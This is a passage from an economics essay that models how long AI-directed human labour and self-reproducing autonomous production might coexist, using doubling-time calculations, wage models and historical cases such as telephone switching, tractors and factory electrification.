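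Firms are most likely to skip AI-directed labour in new plants. A firm that expects capable robots by the time its new factory opens has good reason to design the building for them, since it has no workforce to direct and no old layout to preserve. Existing plants would keep their workers longer, so new plants without people and old plants with AI-directed workers could operate in the same industry at the same time.

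### Supply and demand for robots

AI-directed workers speed up the supply of robots and delay demand for them by similar amounts. With threefold gains and a one-year doubling time, they bring a large robot population forward by about a year and a half. Their higher productivity delays purchases by about 14 months if the cost of robot work halves every two years. But while manufacturers can't meet demand, a firm that keeps its workers mostly lets another firm have the robot sooner. The delay reduces the total number of robots in use only once manufacturers have more than they can sell at a profitable price.

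AI-directed workers would probably speed up the robots at first, while every robot made has a buyer. Later, when robots are plentiful, the workers' high productivity would slow the spread of robots into the workplaces where robots save the least money, such as small plants that run one shift and factories in poor countries.

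## How long would the two run side by side?

An industry that keeps doubling soon overtakes a much larger one that has stopped growing. Suppose fully autonomous production starts at 0.1% of today's output and doubles every year. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so it matches today's output after about ten years. If AI direction has meanwhile raised human output tenfold, as Davidson and Hadshar estimate, autonomous production needs about 13.3 doublings to catch up, which takes about 3.3 years longer.

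More generally, if autonomous production starts at a fraction $a$ of today's output and doubles every $d$ years, and AI direction multiplies human production by $m$, the crossing comes after

$$t = d\,\log_2\frac{m}{a}$$

years. The table also includes the 3.4-fold gain from the middle estimate above.

| Doubling time | Years to match today's output | Years to match 3.4 times today's output | Years to match ten times today's output | Delay from a tenfold gain |
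|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 5.0 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 1.7 years |
| One year | 10.0 | 11.7 | 13.3 | 3.3 years |
| Five years | 49.8 | 58.7 | 66.4 | 16.6 years |

The doubling time matters far more than the gain from AI direction. The starting point matters about as much as the gain, since an autonomous sector that starts at 0.01% of output rather than 0.1% also needs 3.3 more doublings.

Both kinds of production are large for some time before and after autonomous production overtakes human production. If human production stays level, autonomous production must double about 6.3 times to go from 10% to 90% of output. That takes about three years if it doubles every six months, six years if it doubles every year, and 32 years if it doubles every five years.

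Whether the two also *grow* together depends on how long AI direction takes to spread. Suppose it takes ten years and raises human production 3.4-fold. If autonomous production starts in the same year and doubles annually, it supplies 23% of output by the time AI direction has finished spreading, so the two clearly overlap. If it starts four years later, it supplies less than 2%, so the two come one after the other. But if it doubles every six months, it would supply 55% even with the four-year delay.

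In an online summary of their note, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the tenfold gain could come "within a few years" (Forethought). If it took three years, an autonomous sector that started at the same time and doubled every six months would supply less than 1% of output by the end of that period. With such a fast roll-out, AI-directed labour and autonomous production would very likely arrive one after the other, but Amazon's experience with its warehouse managers makes that speed hard to believe.

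### How quickly could robots double?

The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, according to Forethought. In their main text, Davidson and Hadshar expect a doubling time "on the order of a year" for robots that can build more robots, but their appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The difference matters here because ten doublings would take ten years at one year each and 30 years at three.

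Davidson and Hadshar arrive at these figures in two ways. One compares what factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and machines. They give American manufacturing's output in 2022 as $2.6 billion and its physical capital as $5.4 billion. They must mean trillions, but the ratio is the same, and it implies that factories could reproduce their own value in about two years. They shorten this to a year or less because factories without people could run at night and AI might manage them much better.

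This method leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, which would have to grow too. It also counts factories that make soap and biscuits, as if they could make machine tools instead.

The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year would take five months. But each robot costs more if the factory has to earn back its own cost in about a year instead of ten, as in Shulman's example. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and planners whose pay is part of a robot's price. They put less weight on this method.

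They also note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. Those industries could draw on workers and materials from the rest of the economy, as the first robot factories would. Two years therefore seems a reasonable guess for the early doublings, though one year is possible.

Later doublings could be faster, since manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they make more of something. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. Autonomous production then matches today's output in 5.4 years and ten times that output in 5.7. If AI direction made the human economy ten times larger, it would therefore delay the point at which autonomous production catches up by only four months.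 However, the last few doublings in this example take less than two months each, and even the quickest builders now need about six months for a large factory. Unless construction changes completely, the delay will be longer.

### How fast can machines reproduce?

Unlike the factory calculation, Binder's model includes everything the factories need. It uses American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and data on the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

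An invented economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. Making $100 of machines uses up $50 of steel, and each industry needs $1 of machines for every $1 of goods it makes in a year. To produce $100 of machines a year, the machine-builders must hold $100 of machines and the steelmakers $50. If a tenth of all these machines wear out each year, $15 of the new machines replace old ones and $85 expand the stock. The $150 stock therefore grows about 57% a year. Because new machines start producing before the year is over, the stock doubles in about 15 months.

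If steelmaking needed three times as many machines, the two industries would hold $250 worth, and growth would fall to 30% a year. One industry that needs a lot of equipment can slow the whole system.

With hundreds of industries, the maximum self-reproduction rate is the largest $g$ at which every industry can grow in step:

$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx.$$

Here $x$ lists the output of each industry, $A$ the materials each industry uses up, $D$ the equipment that wears out and $B$ the equipment each industry needs. Households do not appear in the equation, because the calculation assumes that the system reinvests everything it makes.

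Binder finds that a fully automated American economy would double in roughly a year. Construction delays lengthen the doubling time, but it stays well under two years. If people consume half the output, it is about 20 months. Making robots and computer chips ten times as expensive changes the result very little, because they are such a small part of the total. Today's economy grows much more slowly mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what it makes, and most of the remaining fifth replaces worn-out equipment.

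Energy is the tightest constraint. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* derives the limit on growth from each sector's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including the inputs it uses indirectly. An economy can't keep growing faster than its slowest essential sector allows. If power plants took two years to produce their own replacement value, for example, the whole economy could grow by at most 50% a year, however quickly robots could build robots. At today's costs, replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

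All of this assumes that machines can already do every job in the system. In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder about the model. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview on a forum, objected that such analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair description of the tables, which give good reason to think that materials and equipment would allow yearly doublings but contain no information about when robots will be able to do jobs such as rebuilding a gearbox.

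### What if people invest in the machines?

An autonomous sector could grow from its own output and from outside investment, which people would keep providing as they do for any promising industry. This investment can substantially change the calculation of when the two cross.

Binder's toy model, the source of the five-year and twelve-year figures given at the start, has a simple equation for this. Let $K$ be the capital of the autonomous sector, $Y$ the yearly output of the ordinary economy and $s$ the share of that output that people invest in the autonomous sector. Then

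$$\frac{dK}{dt} = gK + sY.$$

The first term is the sector's own growth and the second is money from outside. If producing $1 a year takes $\kappa$ dollars of capital, the autonomous sector matches the ordinary economy after

$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{g\kappa}{s}\right)$$

years. With a growth rate of 0.6 a year and $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output, the crossing comes after 4.5 years if people invest 13% of output and 12.5 years if they invest 0.1%. An investment share 130 times as large brings the crossing forward by only eight years, because the sector soon makes far more of its own capital than it receives.

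In this model, AI direction may not delay the crossing. If it makes human production $m$ times as large, the autonomous sector has $m$ times as much output to match, but it also receives $m$ times as much investment if people keep investing the same share, so the two effects cancel. If people instead kept investing the same *amount* as today, a tenfold gain in human production would delay the crossing by 3.7 years at the higher investment rate. The delay would probably fall between these two cases, since workers who produced more would want to spend some of the gain on themselves.

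Outside investment also makes overlap much more likely. The late starter described earlier begins four years into a ten-year roll-out of AI direction and, without outside investment, supplies less than 2% of output by the end. At the same growth rate of 0.6, investing 1% of human production in it each year would raise that share to about 10%, and investing 13% would raise it to about 60%.

An investment share of 13% is extreme, since it would take everything Americans now spend on buildings, equipment and housing. But even 0.1% of American income is about $30 billion a year, or ten times what investors put into humanoid robots in 2025. The size of the investment boom may therefore determine whether AI-directed human labour predominates for a while before fully autonomous production becomes common.

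### Why the first doubling is slow

The toy model treats all capital as alike, but an economy that makes mostly consumer goods and services can't immediately switch to making machine tools. Binder's more detailed model therefore divides the American economy into 71 sectors and calculates the fastest way to shift it towards self-reproduction while people consume at least as much as they do now.

Machinery and metal production double within months, because they are small today compared with what rapid growth requires. Energy output takes longest, doubling in about four to five years in the central cases, which assume realistic saving and construction times. If people save half of national income and new capital comes into use after six months on average, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. By then most of the economy has shifted to making what further growth needs.

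These estimates are optimistic in that the model has a single planner who knows from the first day which sectors to expand, while real investors would disagree, wait for evidence and compete for the same parts. But they are also pessimistic in one respect, because firms would probably have built many robots and robot factories before AI could do every job.

The model also leaves out AI direction, which would be most useful during the slow first doubling. In the investment boom that Binder expects, higher prices for physical goods would bring idle factories back into use. Few robots would be available to staff them, so more people might work in factories than before. An AI system that could help an office worker run a press within weeks would be worth a lot to such a factory, even if the owner had already ordered robots.

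This period would end sooner in the leading country. If each robot does the work of three people, the 20 million robots in the model after about four years could do the work of 60 million, a large part of the American workforce. AI-directed labour could therefore be declining in the United States while still spreading in countries that could not yet buy robots.

### If some tasks stay human

Many economists expect a much slower transition because they doubt that machines will soon take over every necessary task. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses history to estimate how slow it could be. In its model, as in the data model of Farboodi and colleagues, firms assign each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. Tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of only 0.3, so scarce tasks severely limit output.

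By their estimate, people did 67% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 19% in 2023. The human share shrank by about 1.7% a year. At that pace, it would take another 77 years to fall to 5%, and people and machines would work side by side for generations.

Jones and Tonetti project two futures. If AI continues the pattern of automation in private business since 1950, economic growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, and machines eventually do every task, growth becomes explosive, but not until around 2060. In both cases growth speeds up because automation produces more new ideas, which lead to more automation.

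The historical estimates are shaky. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". They conclude that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, this minimum falls to 0.1 points. The 77-year figure could easily be wrong by decades, even if AI doesn't change the trend.

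AI will probably change this. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after a talk by Jones, argues that the long slow decline belongs to a period when each machine could do only one kind of task. Systems that learn many tasks at once became important only in the past decade, and most of Jones and Tonetti's data end too early to show their effect. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical human worker around 2030 and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones's fastest scenario in the talk, apparently from a newer version of the paper, reaches 13%. The economy would double every 5.7 years at 13% growth and every 2.6 years at 30%.

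The same post distinguishes human weak links from other kinds. Once people are no longer necessary for any essential task, the scarcest input will be something like energy, and machines can build more power plants. A shortage of energy slows growth, as it does in Binder's model, but doesn't stop it. A shortage of people is different because people can't be manufactured. So the elasticity matters a great deal until the last essential human task is automated, and much less afterward. For this reason, growth in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so large gains come late.

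The weak-link model also gives a low estimate of what AI direction alone could add. Jones and Tonetti calculate the effect of AI that supplied unlimited cognitive work, on the assumption that such work accounts for a third of GDP. If that third is $c$, output rises by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-c}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the elasticity. At 0.3, output rises by less than a fifth. A gain that small would postpone the crossing by only a quarter of a doubling.

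However, the calculation underestimates AI direction because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed. AI direction would also make manual workers more productive, and some office workers would move to the factory floor. The same omission explains much of the apparent conflict between Jones and Tonetti's figures and Binder's.

### One task in 20

Jones and Tonetti consider a case much like Binder's, in which people do one task in 20 and machines supply unlimited amounts of the other 19. Their formula gives a gain of $20^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$. When the elasticity $\sigma$ is 0.3, the gain is only about 3.6-fold, compared with Binder's 20-fold.

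Jones and Tonetti's 3.6 is the gain in output if the people already doing the last tasks keep producing the same amount. Binder's 20-fold gain comes from everyone else joining them, so that 20 times as many people do those tasks. That gain is possible even if no amount of machine work can make up for a missing human task. If the economy starts with people doing everything and the elasticity is 0.3, both effects apply and output could grow 72-fold (3.6 × 20).

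Binder's figure depends on what "one task in 20" means. If the last tasks take up 5% of the hours people now work, 20 times as many people can do them. But if they are 5% of *all* tasks, including those that machines already do, the increase is smaller. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people now do only 19% of tasks, so concentrating everyone on the last 5% would multiply the workers on each task by only 3.8.

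The length of the overlap also depends on how many people can learn the work. The table assumes that the remainder is 5% of today's human work and that output needs human and machine work in fixed proportions. The last column adds an AI system that doubles what each person gets done.

| Displaced workers who can do the last tasks | Possible growth in output | With AI direction that doubles human output |
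|---|---|---|
| All | 20-fold | 40-fold |
| Half | 10.5-fold | 21-fold |
| A fifth | 4.8-fold | 9.6-fold |
| None | None | 2-fold |

On this reading, Binder's 20-fold figure is therefore an upper limit, unless AI direction raises it. Most people could do the last tasks left to them if those were packing and cleaning, but if they were rebuilding gearboxes and wiring old factories, the third row seems closer, at least for the first few years. The last tasks will probably be difficult, since machines will already have taken over most of the easy work.

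Even so, machines could overtake human production while still depending on people for repairs, because there would be enough people to do the work. An industry that produces 0.1% of today's output and needs people for 5% of its work uses 0.005% of today's workforce. After ten doublings, it matches today's output and uses 5% of the workforce. It can double another 4.3 times before it needs everyone, or 2.3 times if only a fifth of the displaced workers can do the job.

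Binder expects that engineers will have automated the last tasks by the time production has grown 20-fold. If the industry doubled every year, they would have about 14 years from its small beginning. That seems likely to be enough for most tasks, given how quickly robots improved in 2026, but growth alone doesn't guarantee it. If the last task proved impossible to automate, output would level off far above today's, and AI would keep directing the people who did that task.

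### Why wages might rise before they fall

In the gearbox example, better machines made the last human task more valuable before they replaced the worker. The formula Jones and Tonetti use gives the same pattern for a whole economy. Suppose people and machines each start with half the tasks, a machine is as good as a person at any task it can do, the elasticity is 0.5, and the number of workers stays the same. The table below gives output and wages as multiples of their starting values.

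| Stock of machines | Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 80% | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 95% | 10.5 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 100% | 10.5 | 1.0 |

Wages rise as long as firms add machines faster than machines become able to do new tasks. With 20 times as many machines, people earn 7.7 times as much as before if a fifth of tasks still need human workers. When machines can do 95% of tasks, nearly all of that increase disappears, although output is higher than ever. Workers then receive about 5% of total income, compared with half at the start.

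The exact numbers depend on the elasticity and mean little by themselves. But the example shows that a pay rise during the robot boom would be poor evidence that workers are safe, because wages peak when robots are already numerous and only a few human skills remain scarce.

In the version of Jones and Tonetti's model where some tasks always need people, machine work becomes so cheap that almost all income eventually goes to labour. If machines can do everything, almost all income goes to their owners instead. The two futures could look alike for years, with output and wages rising in both.

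AI direction can hold back the rise in pay because it makes human work less scarce. In the third row of the table, doubling what each worker gets done would raise output by a further 38% but leave the wage almost unchanged, at 7.4 times its starting value.

Higher pay may also buy less than it seems to. If a builder's wage rose by 40% during the boom while prices rose by 25%, the builder could afford only 12% more. People outside the booming trades, such as teachers or pensioners, would face the same prices without the pay rise. Prices should fall later, when factories have grown enough to make more consumer goods as well as more machines.

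Once a robot can do a job as well as a person, the cost of using it sets a ceiling on the wage. Suppose a robot costs $30,000, works around the clock and must earn back its full price every year, because investors could double their money elsewhere in a fast-growing economy. It would then cost about $3.40 an hour, not counting power and repairs. A factory worker on $30 an hour could not compete for long. A robot that worked at Shoba Kirubakaran's speed would have to cost less than about $3,500 to undercut the 40 cents an hour she earns in Karur.

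## What happened in earlier automation?

American telephone companies, farmers and manufacturers all took decades to switch to machines that eventually replaced nearly everything they had used before. The old methods survived alongside the new ones for most of that time, and their use in telephone exchanges and factories even kept growing for a while.

| | First use | Half use | Near-complete use |
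|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic switching at AT&T | 1919 (invented in 1889) | late 1930s | 1978 |
| Tractors on American farms | around 1910 | early 1940s | around 1960 |
| Electric motors in American factories | 1883 | about 1919 | 1929 (nearly 80%) |

The dates are only roughly comparable because they are based on different measures: the share of AT&T's network with dial service, the decline in farm horses and mules, and the share of factory machine power that came from electric motors.

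### Telephone exchanges

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that connected telephone calls without an operator. AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, installed its first dial telephones 30 years later and replaced its last local operators in 1978, on an island with about 2,000 people. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why this took so long. AT&T had plenty of capital, made its own equipment and operated on an enormous scale, so the usual explanations for slow adoption don't apply.

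AT&T delayed automating telephone switching partly because the early machines weren't good enough. When it tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it found no real savings, because operators already gave fast and accurate service almost everywhere. The machines took about another decade to match them. In 1917 AT&T began advising its local companies to automate in large cities.

Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know a number. To replace them, AT&T needed new handsets, new directories, new ways of billing and customers who were willing to dial. It also had to change how telephone numbers worked. Callers had asked for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and they couldn't dial a name until AT&T put letters next to the numbers on the dial.

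Feigenbaum and Gross capture this problem in a simple model. Switching interacts with every other activity in the firm, such as billing, and the cost of activity $i$ is

$$g_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha(\gamma_0 + \gamma_i) - \beta\,[\gamma_0 = \gamma_i].$$

Here $\gamma_0$ is 1 if switching is automatic and 0 if it is manual, and $\gamma_i$ is defined the same way for the other activity. Automating both saves $\alpha$, and the firm saves a further $\beta$ when both are manual or both are automatic. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.2. The cost is 0.80 when both are manual. Automating only switching raises it to 0.85, because the firm loses more from the mismatch than it saves from the machine. Automating both lowers it to 0.50. A firm in this position may automate nothing for years and then automate both activities at once.

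Large cities automated their telephone exchanges first. Manual service became harder to run as a city grew, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. With 45,000 subscribers, there are more than a billion. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least partly automated, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. AT&T noted a shortage of operators in its records, but cities where more young women had jobs did not switch earlier. On the flooded Mississippi farms, by contrast, the loss of workers did lead farmers to bring in machines.

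Small towns, where a large part of the population lived, had much less to gain from automatic exchanges. The delay also occurred without AT&T or American regulation. State-owned services in Britain and Australia both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain didn't close its last manual exchange until 1976, and Australia until 1991.

The number of telephone operators kept rising for at least the first decade of automation. Feigenbaum and Gross's census figures imply about 140,000 in 1920 and nearly 190,000 in 1930, by which time 32% of AT&T's network had dial service. Demand for calls was growing faster than machines were replacing operators. But in places with up to 100,000 people, the whole town usually switched to dial at once, and the number of operators then fell by nearly half. So the two systems overlapped for a long time nationally, although most towns went straight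 from one to the other.

### Tractors and horses

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. A steady decline would have halved the number by about 1943. Tractor numbers grew fastest after 1940, so the early 1940s are a reasonable guess for the halfway point in the switch from animals to tractors.

Many economists have concluded that farmers were too slow to buy tractors. Sally Clarke estimated that half the corn belt farmers who should have owned a tractor in 1929 didn't. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that farmers mostly had good reasons to wait. In their model, farmers always choose the most profitable mix of tractors, horses and labour, with no delay for learning or borrowing. Given the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the model produces a rise in tractor numbers close to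 the real one.

Better tractors account for much of this rise. The average inflation-adjusted price changed little after 1920, but an index of quality more than doubled by 1955. When the model holds quality at its 1910 level, farmers buy far fewer tractors in every decade.

Wages affected tractor adoption because working with horses took more labour. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, fell by half in the next four years and then doubled during the 1940s. The model predicts that there would have been about 30% fewer tractors in the late 1950s if wages had stayed at their 1910 level.

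Tractors and horses coexisted for decades even though they were close substitutes. Manuelli and Seshadri estimate an elasticity of substitution of about 5.5 between tractor work and horse work. This is evidence that old and new methods can coexist for a long time without being complements, simply because the new one becomes cheaper slowly.

The model is less accurate for horses. It predicts a much steeper decline after 1940 than occurred, so farmers seem to have kept their horses longer than costs alone can explain. They also continued to invest in horses while the total number was falling.

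Early tractors could do only some farm jobs. Gross finds in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that they spread rapidly where they were useful, but were adopted more widely only once more general designs were available. Robots that pick warehouse items or carry pallets may be at a similar stage.

Horses are an imperfect comparison for AI-directed workers because nobody found a way to double a horse's output. A worker whose output is rising is harder to replace, as AT&T found when it compared its first machines with well-organised operators.

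### Factory electrification

Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the factory ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983) describes in *From Shafts to Wires* how manufacturers replaced this system in stages. At first they swapped the engine for a large electric motor and left the shafts in place. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

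This saved little money, because fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production. The machines also had to stay in rows under the shafts. Later, in group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for a few machines, so one department could stop without stopping the whole factory. In unit drive, which came after that, every machine had its own motor. Manufacturers could then place machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and build lighter, single-storey factories. F. B. Crocker, an engineering professor, reported in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20% to 30% with the same floor space, machines and workers.

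Most of the productivity gains came much later. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power for driving machinery in 1899 and 25% in 1909. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) puts the share at just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after about three decades of growth below 1% a year.

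*The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes Paul David's 1990 explanation of why factories were slow to switch to electricity. Manufacturers still had working factories built for steam and water power, and replacing them was unprofitable. Electric factories also needed new layouts, which architects and engineers had to learn to design one factory at a time.

Old factories can't be the whole explanation, though, because manufacturers were still adding steam and water power on a large scale more than 15 years after the first factory motor. Devine's figures for total power capacity imply that the power reaching machines without electric motors rose from about 9.5 million horsepower in 1899 to about 14 million in 1909, then fell back to about 9.5 million by 1929.

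David and Wright give two more reasons for the timing. Electricity from public utilities became much cheaper in real terms after about 1914, and the end of mass immigration from Europe helped raise industrial wages, relative to other prices, to 50–70% above their level a decade earlier. Electrification therefore spread rapidly when the new method was getting cheaper and labour more expensive, much as tractors did in the 1940s.

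Group drive is perhaps the closest of these cases to AI-directed labour. It gave factories part of the benefit of electricity while keeping most of the old machinery in use. By 1904 most observers expected individual motors to replace it on nearly all large tools, yet it remained a major form of electric drive through the First World War, and engineers were still defending it in 1926. A few factories kept even the original long shafts until the 1960s. If AI direction gives existing plants a similar share of the benefit of full autonomy at a low price, it could also remain in use longer than predicted.

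### Why people keep learning an old trade

Workers, like firms, can continue to invest in an old technology. *Vintage Human Capital, Growth, and Diffusion of New Technology* (Chari and Hopenhayn, 1991) models an economy in which better technologies keep appearing and each requires its own skills. Workers learn a technology when young and use the skill when older. A young worker may sensibly choose an old technology because it has many experienced people to work with, while the newest has hardly any.

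A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose $E$ experienced workers and $N$ novices together produce

$$Y = A\sqrt{EN},$$

where $A$ measures how good the technology is. One more novice then adds $\tfrac{1}{2}A\sqrt{E/N}$, which is larger when experienced workers are plentiful. Let the old technology have $A = 1$ and 100 experienced workers, and the new one $A = 1.5$ and only ten. If 110 novices choose by starting pay alone, about 90 join the old technology and 20 the new one, even though the new one is 50% better.

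Those novices become the experienced workers of the next generation. With 110 novices in each group, 18% of the first group choose the new technology, followed by 34% of the second and 53% of the third. People who also considered their later earnings would move to it somewhat sooner. If the new technology were three times as good as the old one, 47% of the first group and 89% of the second would choose it.

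Chari and Hopenhayn get the same broad pattern from their full model, in which use of a technology peaks some time after it appears and faster technical progress shifts workers towards newer technologies. An earlier version, *Vintage Human Capital and the Diffusion of New Technology* (1986), proves that the outcome is Pareto optimal (nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off), so slow adoption in the model is not a mistake.

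Workers can still be hurt. In *Experience vs. obsolescence*, which extends the model, the extra pay for skill with a technology shrinks as the technology ages and disappears when it does. Workers who then switch to a new technology take a sharp pay cut. A young mechanic who spends four years learning to rebuild gearboxes in the car-parts plant is taking this risk.

Robots would weaken the mechanism, because a new kind of robot doesn't need a generation of experienced colleagues. Once one robot has learned to fit a die, its maker can copy the skill to all the others. AI coaching would also weaken the mechanism among people if novices could learn from the system instead of older workers. The model is therefore a better guide to why people would keep entering manual trades than to how long firms would take to adopt robots.

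### Would AI be as slow?

The automatic switch, the tractor and the electric motor initially offered most users little or no improvement. Each spread first where its advantage was greatest, and its full benefit usually depended on changes to everything around it. Robots today fit this pattern fairly well, since many still need people nearby. But advanced AI might have two abilities that the three earlier machines lacked.

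Earlier technologies could not plan their own installation. AT&T spent years testing equipment, rewriting procedures and persuading local managers, and factory owners who wanted to electrify had to wait for engineers with the right experience. An AI system that could redesign a car-parts plant could do the same for thousands of plants at once and pass on what it learned from each. Such a system could have removed much of the delay in electrification and a large part of the first 30 years of AT&T's automation. It would do less to shorten the time needed to put up buildings, get approval from regulators or wear out a factory that still makes money.

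A general-purpose robot might also require less redesign. AT&T's switch did one part of the operator's job, so the company had to find another way to do the rest. A robot that could do the whole job could have sat at the switchboard, connected the calls and written the tickets. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast dial telephones with hybrid seed corn, which spread quickly where it suited local conditions because farmers could plant it without changing much else. According to estimates that Manuelli and Seshadri cite, hybrid corn took only four to 12 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use.

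A robot in a workplace built for people may bring only part of the possible gain, as electric motors did when factories used them to turn the old shafts. Firms might adopt such robots quickly and still take many years to build plants designed around them.

The machines in these cases also could not reproduce themselves. Only horses could, and they were still replaced. A shortage of machines was not the main reason for any of the delays, so robots that build robots would not necessarily have avoided them. Self-reproduction would still help by making robots cheaper, and it would make old factories matter less. The capital stock of American manufacturing took about 12 years to double between 1899 and 1919. In an industry that doubled every year, the original plants would make up only about 3% of capacity after five years, even if none of them changed.

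Binder accepts that slow adoption could delay an industrial explosion but argues that it would not stop one. Nobody knows whether AI able to do all human cognitive work will arrive in 2030 or 2050, and Binder calls a few years of slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with that uncertainty. Binder also expects AI workers to spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like cars or trains, and notes that people took up generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet.

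The new machine took over almost completely in all three historical cases, which supports the first part of this argument. But these are famous examples of successful automation, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. By contrast, nuclear power, which Manuelli and Seshadri also discuss, rose from under 4% of American electricity in 1971 to around 20% by 1990, then stopped gaining share as oil became cheaper and waste storage remained expensive. Binder would answer that countries compete, and that a country that allowed robots would soon be vastly richer than one that didn't. This seems right for a technology that multiplies output, but less so for one that only makes it somewhat cheaper.

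The estimate of "a few years" is harder to defend. Manuelli and Seshadri cite research on 265 innovations, most of which took between 15 and 30 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual use. Half that time would still be roughly seven to 15 years. An autonomous sector that doubled every year would need only about six years to go from 10% to 90% of output, close to the pace of hybrid corn. The rapid spread of generative AI is weak evidence that autonomous production would spread as quickly, because a person can try a chatbot on a phone they already own, while a plant has to buy, install and maintain robots.

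A ten-year delay may have little effect on whether an industrial explosion ever happens, but it matters a great deal to the order of the two stages. If slow adoption delayed AI direction and robots equally, both would arrive later but in the same pattern. The cases above suggest that it would delay robots more, because changes that involved new equipment and layouts took longest. Existing plants would then spend more years with AI-directed workers.
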